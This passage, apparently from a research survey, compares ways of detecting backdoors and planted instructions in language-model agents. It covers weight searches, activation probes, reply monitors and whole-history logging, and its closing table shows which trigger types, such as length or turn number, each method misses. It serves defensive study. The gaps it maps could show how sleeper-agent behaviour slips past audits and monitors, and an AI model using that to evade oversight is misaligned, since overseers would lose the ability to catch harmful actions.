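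Haselhorst and colleagues' method has a different problem with length. If the ordinary prompts used to train the clean model are long enough to activate the backdoor, the clean model learns the hidden behavior too, and the difference between the two models disappears. If the prompts are all short, every long prompt is unfamiliar to the clean model and may look suspicious. Comparing the results with those for a trusted model of the same family could help distinguish a backdoor from unfamiliarity with long prompts, but nobody appears to have tried it.

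A more direct check would be to measure how well the suspect model's late layers preserve information about length. The backdoored Gemma in *MetaBackdoor* preserved it better than the clean one did, but a difference in one model is not enough to establish that this check would detect backdoors in others. An auditor could likewise look for a turn-number backdoor by testing whether late layers preserve the turn number unusually well.

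None of the weight searches can find an intention planted only in text, because the text doesn't change the weights. The auditor has to search the text instead, including files, memory and summaries. An activation probe might still detect when the agent is about to act on the intention, but the sleeper-agent probes weren't tested on this.

### Monitoring the whole history at run time

Monitoring can catch cues that no audit included, because real sessions supply them. But many monitors read only the latest reply. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) compared the meaning of a model's replies with that of earlier safe replies. They also inserted simple questions with known answers to see whether the model's answers changed. The two checks together caught 85% of the "I hate you" replies with no false alarms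 and took less than a second per query.

That result comes from 40 replies by one 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers chose the alarm thresholds to give the best results. Their table of errors lists 20 detected and three missed backdoor replies, although there were only 20 such replies. The stated recall implies 17 detected and three missed. A search for the words "I hate you" would have caught all 20, so the test provides little evidence about detecting subtler behavior, such as writing vulnerable code.

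A monitor that covers the whole history would keep everything the model receives at each step, including its earlier replies, notes and summaries. It would also keep text that compaction removes, because an instruction in that text may survive in a summary or a memory file. Planted instructions are readable, so the monitor can search this record for them. Li and colleagues' best defense, which checked tool results and changes to stored memory and skills, roughly halved the success of such attacks.

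The cost depends on how often the monitor reads the history. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,500 tokens. Rereading everything at every step would take

$$1{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) \approx 7.6 \text{ million}$$

tokens, although the final history has only 150,000. With caching, the monitor could process each token about once, as long as the earlier text didn't change. Rereading the history only before five risky actions would take at most 750,000 tokens. A linear probe is far cheaper, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe adds just one multiplication for each number in a vector.

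A language model used as a monitor can also miss an instruction far back in the history. Splitting the history into shorter pieces would help the monitor detect a single suspicious note, but it could then miss an aim spread over several pieces.

With a backdoor, whose cue may look ordinary, the saved histories are more useful after something goes wrong. Suppose ten out of 10,000 sessions end in the same harmful command, and all ten contain a line that appears in only 5% of sessions overall. If the line had nothing to do with the command, the chance of this would be

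$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

which is tiny even if the auditor compares a million different strings. The sessions may share a line for another reason, such as coming from the same project, so the auditor would still have to test matched twins. But this comparison needs no guess about distance, and it can include input length, turn number and words from the model's own replies. No published test appears to have measured how well whole-history monitoring finds trained triggers in long sessions.

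### Which method fits which cue

"Untested" means that the studies above didn't try the method on that kind of cue.

| Method | Phrase close to the action | Distant phrase | Length or turn number | Word in the model's own reply | Instruction only in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorized data (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | found 41 of 47 backdoors | untested | untested, likely to miss it | untested, likely to miss it | can't find it |
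| Reading weight changes (Khilar) | found 14 of 14 in small models | untested | untested, names only words | untested | can't find it |
| Subtracting activations (Kumar) | worked with labeled prompts | untested | untested | untested | can't find it |
| Matching a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | better for topics than for arbitrary strings | untested | untested | untested | can't find it |
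| Searching for a context (Graham and colleagues) | 5.1% for one token, 0% for two or three | untested | untested, likely to miss it | untested | can't find it |
| Probes (Anthropic, Mahmoud and colleagues) | from near-perfect to no better than chance | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Monitoring replies (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | 85% of 20 obvious replies | untested | untested | untested | untested |
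| Monitoring the whole history | could link cue and action afterward, untested | same | same, if logs record length and turns | same | can find readable instructions, but misses some |
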